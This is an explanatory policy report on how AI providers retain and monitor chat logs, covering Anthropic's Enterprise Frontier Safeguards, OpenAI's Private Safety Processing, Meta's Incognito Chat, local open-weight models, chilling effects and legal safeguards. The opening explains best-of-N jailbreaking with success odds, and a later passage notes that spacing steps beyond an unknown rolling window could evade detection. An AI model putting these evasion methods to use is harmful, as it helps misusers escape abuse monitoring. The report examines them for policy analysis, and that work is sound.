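Attackers can also send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one works, a method called best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who sent 300 versions would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The repeated attempts would be obvious to anyone who could compare them.

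Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this method as one reason for a rule that took effect on 9 June 2026. Businesses using the company's most capable models had to let it keep their data for 30 days, even if they had zero data retention for other models. A small group of approved reviewers can open retained chats in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

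The rule was a problem for banks and other regulated businesses. They had to notify their customers and rewrite contracts if they added another company that stores sensitive data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which entered public beta in November 2026. The customer stores the conversations, and automated systems analyse them there. At a bank that uses all of its options, it would work like this:

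1. A bank employee or AI agent sends Claude a request and gets an answer.
2. The text goes into the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.
3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic, comparing activity across sessions and accounts.
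4. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses.
5. The bank's security team collects the alert and investigates, using the conversations in its own storage.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen passwords or access keys. Fraud isn't among its examples, so EFS might not flag a series of payroll emails.

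The announcement says alerts go directly to the customer and doesn't mention a separate signal to Anthropic, so it is unclear how much Anthropic learns about a flagged case. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and some Google services, the cloud company runs the monitoring and all the data stays in its own environment. Anthropic may learn even less in those cases.

Anthropic's documentation is also unclear about whether the company may keep flagged EFS chats. It describes EFS as a form of zero data retention, but says the company may keep flagged chats under any such arrangement. Read literally, that exception covers EFS, although Pogorelec reports that no employee of Anthropic or a cloud company can review EFS conversations.

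Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. In the ShinyHunters case, an alert might have led the owner of the stolen access key to cancel it sooner. But if the customer is a fraudulent company, an alert could reveal that the system had detected its scheme, and the company could change its methods. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should reduce this risk, but even an honest bank may prefer not to publicise an employee's crime. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions no duty to report what an investigation finds.

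Attackers who space out their steps might also avoid detection. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is. If it were 30 days, someone who took one step every five weeks would never have two steps in the window at once.

Anthropic currently monitors some customers less than it wanted to. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible organisations can use Claude Fable 5.2 and two earlier versions with zero data retention while EFS is being introduced. The company still checks their traffic as it arrives but has no stored conversations to compare over time.

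### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026 and planned to start introducing it in September. Customers can keep the conversations on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

OpenAI's description is clearer about what the provider learns. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer's account. A customer that appeals can choose to share more.

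| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Can software compare requests over time? | Who investigates a flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legacy zero data retention | Nobody at the provider, with exceptions such as flagged chats | No | The provider, if it kept the chat |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes | Approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer |
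| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | Yes | The customer, though OpenAI can act on the alert |

Under both new systems, "zero data retention" means that the log is stored but the provider can't read it. A detective investigating a bank employee would have to get the conversations from the bank. OpenAI could give AISI monthly totals of alerts by category and severity, but it couldn't say how many were real. AISI would have to ask the customers, whose security teams could report how many alerts they had investigated and how many of those were real.

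### WhatsApp's Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026 Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its Meta AI chatbot on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) says the conversations are processed in an environment "that even Meta can't see" and disappear by default. Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a technology that WhatsApp already used for features such as message summaries.

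The model runs on Meta's servers, not on the user's phone, and uses the kind of protected hardware found in secure enclaves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such systems generally send the question over an encrypted channel to the protected hardware, which decrypts and processes it, then returns the answer the same way.

Meta can see that someone has used WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, but not the prompts or answers, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Investigators might therefore learn from Meta that a suspect had used it, but they would have to look for the conversation on the suspect's phone, where it may already have disappeared.

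The promise depends on the hardware and the software running inside it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on protected hardware using indirect clues, such as the timing of a processor's memory access. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) said questions remained about how to verify Meta's claims.

Slower performance is unlikely to stop other companies from copying the idea. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports tests in which the encrypted link between a protected processor and a protected graphics chip slowed a small Llama model by less than 7% and barely slowed a larger one.

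### The dispute over unreadable chats

Christakis argues that if a provider can't read a conversation, it can't easily be referred to police, demanded by a government, obtained in a lawsuit or exposed in a data breach. A court couldn't get millions of Incognito Chats from Meta the way the newspapers got ChatGPT logs from OpenAI. A reverse-prompt warrant would also fail, because Meta couldn't search the text for a match.

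But he also warns that a provider can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation. With a system like Incognito Chat, OpenAI's staff couldn't have read the Tumbler Ridge user's messages, and the company would have had no transcript to share with police afterwards. Still, OpenAI could read the messages and did not call the police, so readable logs can help prevent an attack only if someone recognises the danger and acts on it.

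The argument resembles the long dispute over end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Police have complained that encryption hides criminals' plans, while its defenders say giving police access would make everyone else's messages less secure. The chatbot case differs from this dispute in two important ways.

A chatbot conversation that the company cannot read is in one respect more secret than an encrypted message between two people. An accomplice who receives a criminal's WhatsApp message can show it to the police, but nobody else reads the criminal's chat with Meta AI.

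Meta's model still has to process the prompt to answer it, so it can refuse to write the payroll email. It can also respond to a threat of violence by ending the conversation and giving the number of a crisis service, as Canada's Bill C-34 would require. Meta has more responsibility here than for messages between users, because its own product would be writing the scam email.

An interruption wouldn't stop someone who had already decided to attack, but software inside the protected hardware could in principle also send out an alert. *Innovating Augmented Reality Security* (2025) suggests that such hardware could allow moderation of encrypted messages without exposing their text to the cloud provider. OpenAI plans something similar for businesses, but a business has a security team that can open the conversation and check the alert, while a private user has no equivalent. If Meta or the police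 received the alert, they would have to act without seeing the evidence, and for a rare crime nearly all the alerts could be false. Letting an employee read flagged chats would solve that problem, but Meta could then no longer promise users that nobody else can read their chats.

Unreadable chats also make a chatbot harder to study. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker can't see what users asked. AISI could test Incognito Chat with its own prompts, but neither AISI nor Meta could read a sample of real conversations to find new tricks or false alarms. Meta could collect noisy counts from inside the protected hardware, as Google does with Recorder, but it would need to tell users.

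### Models on the user's own computer

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can download these open-weight models and run them without an internet connection. If the payroll fraudster did this, no provider could receive his request, score it or close his account. The only record would be on his computer, if the software saved one.

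Police could find that record if they seized the computer, but they would first have to suspect him. AISI could learn about the case from the police, or from the scam emails that reached Marlow Freight, although the emails alone might not show that he had used AI.

Open-weight models are easier than commercial ones to test. AISI can download one without the developer's permission and measure how readily it writes scam emails, including after someone has altered it to refuse less. As with any test, the results wouldn't show how many criminals use the model.

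Many people use open-weight models through a company's servers rather than at home, and that company may keep logs. The rules can differ from those for commercial models. On Bedrock, Amazon keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but it exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

Local models probably leave a bigger gap in the evidence on fraud than on advanced hacking. A less capable model can write a convincing fake payroll email, while someone attacking a well-defended network has more reason to use the strongest commercial models, even though companies monitor their use.

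### How much use falls outside the logs

No reliable figure appears to exist for the share of AI use that leaves no log a provider can read. Nobody can directly count conversations on private computers, and a model's download count doesn't show how often people use it.

Revenue figures don't show what share of conversations falls under zero data retention either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, but only some of those businesses have zero data retention. Revenue also tracks the number of conversations poorly, because one software agent working overnight can cost more than months of ordinary chats.

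Providers measure business customers' traffic to bill for it, so they could publish the share covered by zero data retention without revealing any text. For local models, if police completed the anonymous form after each fraud case, they could also use it to record whether the suspect had run the AI tool on his own computer.

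## Surveillance risks and the safeguards proposed

Providers can read ordinary chats on their main consumer services, and some users may ask fewer questions if they think officials can read them too. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decided not to ask.

### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Penney (*Chilling Effects*, 2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as Hamas and ammonium nitrate, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about a fifth, from about 2.78 million before the news to 2.25 million after it.

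Penney then compared the trends before and after June 2013, leaving out the Hamas article because two conflicts in Gaza had sharply increased its views. Views of the other 47 articles immediately dropped by just under 25%, then kept falling by about 26,000 a month. Before June 2013, they had been rising by about 41,000 a month.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15% at the same time, so fear of surveillance could account for only about ten percentage points of the drop. A comparison group of 25 articles about domestic security showed little change, which supports Penney's explanation. His survey supports it less well. He asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

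A Swiss experiment gives better evidence of cause, but the effects were small. Festic, Büchi and colleagues, in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, sent 827 internet users up to 19 news articles each over six weeks in 2023. Each time, they randomly assigned each participant an article that mentioned data tracking or one on the same subject that didn't. After the tracking articles, participants' comfort with sharing an opinion online was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable were 13% lower for searching for information on the subject and 23% lower for disclosing something personal.

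Imitation might explain part of this. One tracking article described women deleting their period-tracking apps, so its readers also learned how other people had reacted, while its counterpart reported only on a new abortion ban. Participants who happened to get more tracking articles overall weren't consistently less comfortable than the rest.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on chatbots. Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist at Simon Fraser University, noted in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* (2026), which first appeared in The Conversation, that no one had studied whether police referrals deter people from seeking help. Bélisle-Pipon argues that people confide in chatbots because the exchange feels private, so the most vulnerable may be the first to stop.

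Interviews suggest that the effect depends on the topic. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Most accepted the risks they saw, including government surveillance, because the answers were useful, but they were more worried about asking questions on abortion. All 18 already used chatbots, so the study can't measure how many people avoid them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that a majority of American adults who don't use chatbots gave data privacy as a reason, though that concern could as easily be about advertisers as the police.

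Many users may not yet be censoring their chats because they don't know who can get them. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. DuckDuckGo has an interest in results like this because it advertises its chatbot service as private. But if the figure is roughly right, users' behaviour today is a poor guide to how they would react to news that AISI had received 100,000 conversations. Wikipedia traffic, for example, fell after the secret programme became public.

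### What users consider acceptable

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate invented cases in which someone shared their conversations. The ratings did not differ measurably by recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) or by purpose (advertising, fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI).

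Procedure mattered only a little. On a 100-point scale of how appropriate the sharing was, ratings were about four points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent, and about two points lower when personal details stayed in the text. Even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of those details, the estimated rating for a hospital was only 41.

AISI therefore couldn't assume that users would accept the research because it served a good cause. Telling users about it would be fairer than hiding it, but the Swiss results suggest that a notice could also make some of them less willing to ask questions.

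### From research to policing

Between 2001 and 2006, researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised to keep each interview sealed until the speaker died. In 2011, the US government subpoenaed tapes on behalf of British authorities investigating a 1972 murder. The courts rejected the argument that academic confidentiality protected the tapes, although an appeal cut the number of interviews covered from 85 to 11. Prosecutors in Belfast later charged a man based partly on the recordings, but in 2019 a judge ruled them inadmissible.

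Singapore's government made a similar promise about its Covid contact-tracing app, TraceTogether. Ministers said in 2020 that the data would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could demand the data under existing criminal law and had already used it in a murder investigation. The next month Parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime.

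In both cases the people who made the promise may well have meant it, but they had no legal power to keep it. AISI has much closer ties to the police than Boston College had, because it works with the Home Office and national security partners. No public evidence shows that AISI has passed a user's conversation to either. But a detective who learned that it held the Marlow Freight transcript could ask for a copy, and data protection law would often let AISI hand it over.

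The surest protection is for AISI never to hold the transcript. Christakis argues more generally that system design can give an assurance that policy alone can't. If AISI receives only group summaries or noisy counts, a detective who wants the transcript still has to go to the provider with a warrant, as before the research began.

### Harm to people nobody names

Statistics can harm people without identifying any of them. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for small areas, which helped it plan their removal and detention. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau gave border and homeland security officials tables showing where people of Arab ancestry lived, some broken down by ZIP code. Anyone could have compiled these tables from published census data.

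A safety body could accidentally cause a milder version of this harm. Suppose one in 100,000 chats involves planning a fraud, in both English and Portuguese, but a provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent English chats and 0.3% of innocent Portuguese ones. A table of flags by language would make Portuguese speakers look about three times as likely to be fraudsters. A bank that saw the table might start delaying their payments.

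Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide facts about large groups. AISI would do better to leave out nationality, religion and language unless a research question needs them, and to have someone check the error rate for each group before publishing a comparison.

### Standing access in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied to services for the Chinese public since August 2023, make reporting compulsory for a wide range of conduct. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must act against the user, for example by suspending the service, and must keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion or damages the country's image, so the reporting duty can extend to political speech.

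Article 11 of the measures also gives users some protection by barring providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that identify a user. This restrains companies more than the state, because the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies. The Data Security Law requires those agencies to follow strict approval procedures when they collect data, but it doesn't require a judge's approval.

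The Cybersecurity Law also requires network logs to be kept for at least six months. It defines these as records of how the network is running and of security incidents, so it doesn't clearly require a transcript of every chat. None of these laws expressly gives officials a live feed. But a Chinese provider can't refuse the police the way an American company can refuse AISI, and the 2023 measures don't require anyone to publish how many users providers have reported.

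### Who fears what

EFF compares chat logs to letters and emails, and wants the government to get a warrant for them. It asks AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. These promises would help against a broad reverse-prompt warrant, but they cover only legal demands. A company could keep all three and still voluntarily send AISI 100,000 conversations.

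Bélisle-Pipon objects to OpenAI's voluntary promise, made after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, to report users to the police more readily. He calls this "surveillance substitution" because the company watches its users more closely while nobody regulates how its models respond to them. He wants Parliament to set the threshold for referrals and an independent body of professionals to assess flagged conversations. He also wants rules on how chatbots must be designed and tested.

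His independent body would answer to the public, unlike OpenAI's reviewers. But more people would read private chats, some perhaps on the state's behalf, and urgent cases could be slowed down. Geist (2026) is warier of the whole approach and argues that making companies liable for failing to report users would encourage them to watch everyone more closely.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against Bill C-34, warns in *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the proposals made since the shooting, together with the lawful access bill, C-22, would make it normal for officials to see private information without enough judicial oversight. It wants narrow, warrant-based safeguards. A warrant requirement suits a police investigation, but it would not have helped with the account OpenAI banned in June 2025, because the police didn't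 know the account existed.

Others see more danger in misuse that nobody outside the companies notices. De Mello Barreto, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, is most concerned about people who use AI to create deadly viruses or attack critical infrastructure. He thinks the known incidents are probably a small fraction of the total, and notes that someone banned by one provider can move to another that doesn't know about the ban. He therefore thinks a central reporting system is needed, though he also calls for strict limits on monitoring.

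This argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for payroll fraud. A single engineered virus could kill a great many people before anyone traced it to a chatbot. Payroll fraud leaves victims who complain and bank records that police can follow, so officials have other ways to learn about it.

### Which safeguards exist

De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards for a law that would require AI companies to monitor their users. Software would scan only for signs of a few catastrophic dangers, and companies couldn't send the government unflagged chats in bulk. The data would be deleted on a set date unless a warrant preserved it, and police couldn't use it for other crimes. Independent boards would watch for scope creep, and users could sue over improper access.

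Few of these limits exist in laws written for AI logs, although other laws contain similar ones.

| Safeguard | A similar rule already in law | Still only a proposal for AI logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow harm categories | Singapore's seven categories of crime for contact-tracing data | A fixed list of dangers |
| No bulk transfer of unflagged chats | The US ban on disclosing content, with its exceptions | A ban that also covers research abroad |
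| Deletion dates | The UK and EU rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary, relaxed for research | A fixed date |
| Ban on secondary use | US certificates of confidentiality for research | The same protection for a safety body's data |
| Independent review | Judicial commissioners, for British surveillance warrants | A board that reviews AI monitoring |
| Published counts | US figures on emergency disclosures to the Justice Department | Counts of all referrals and transfers to safety bodies |
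| Separation of research from enforcement | The UK research condition, which rules out most decisions about individuals | A legal barrier between AISI and the police |

New legislation may not fill these gaps soon. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that dozens of American state bills deal with chatbot safety but few with privacy. A model bill from the Consumer Federation of America does raise the issue of government access to chat logs, which he lists among the open policy questions.

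Narrow categories would limit what officials receive, but they would rule out most of AISI's work on fraud, and software would still have to scan every conversation to find the dangerous ones. A ban on transferring unflagged chats would protect the largest number of innocent people, but it would make it harder to find dangerous chats that a classifier missed. A clean room would ease that trade-off, because AISI could check a small random sample there without taking any chats away.

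Deletion dates are an easier safeguard to accept. AISI could delete its copies of the logs after checking its results, but other researchers could then no longer repeat the work. Deletion wouldn't affect the provider's copy, which police could still seek with a warrant.

A legal ban on secondary use would address the problem at Boston College most directly. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality generally stops researchers from disclosing participants' sensitive, identifiable information in legal proceedings without the participants' consent, even under subpoena. Congress designed these certificates for health and behavioural research. A British equivalent for AISI would protect users better than a promise in a privacy notice, because AISI could use it to refuse a detective's request.

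An absolute ban on police use of the data would fail if a researcher reading a sample of suspected frauds found a user planning to kill his wife that weekend. De Mello Barreto's version would let police use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, which probably doesn't include a single murder.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) proposes conditions under which companies may disclose conversations, and these could serve as the exception here. A person, not just software, must find a serious risk to someone's life or physical safety. As a rule, the risk must be imminent and the target identifiable. The company should hand over as little as possible, and the state should separately limit any use of the conversation to punish the user for what he wrote. The study found that none of the companies it examined had published conditions this specific.

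These conditions would cover the planned murder and exclude the payroll fraud. They might also have excluded the Tumbler Ridge user, since OpenAI said that in June 2025 it saw no credible and imminent plan.

If AISI adopted such an exception, someone outside both the research team and the police should decide when it applies, because a researcher who works with the Home Office every week may find it hard to refuse a colleague there. AISI could also publish how often it used the exception. If the number rose from two a year to 200, Parliament would have good reason to ask whether the research had turned into policing.
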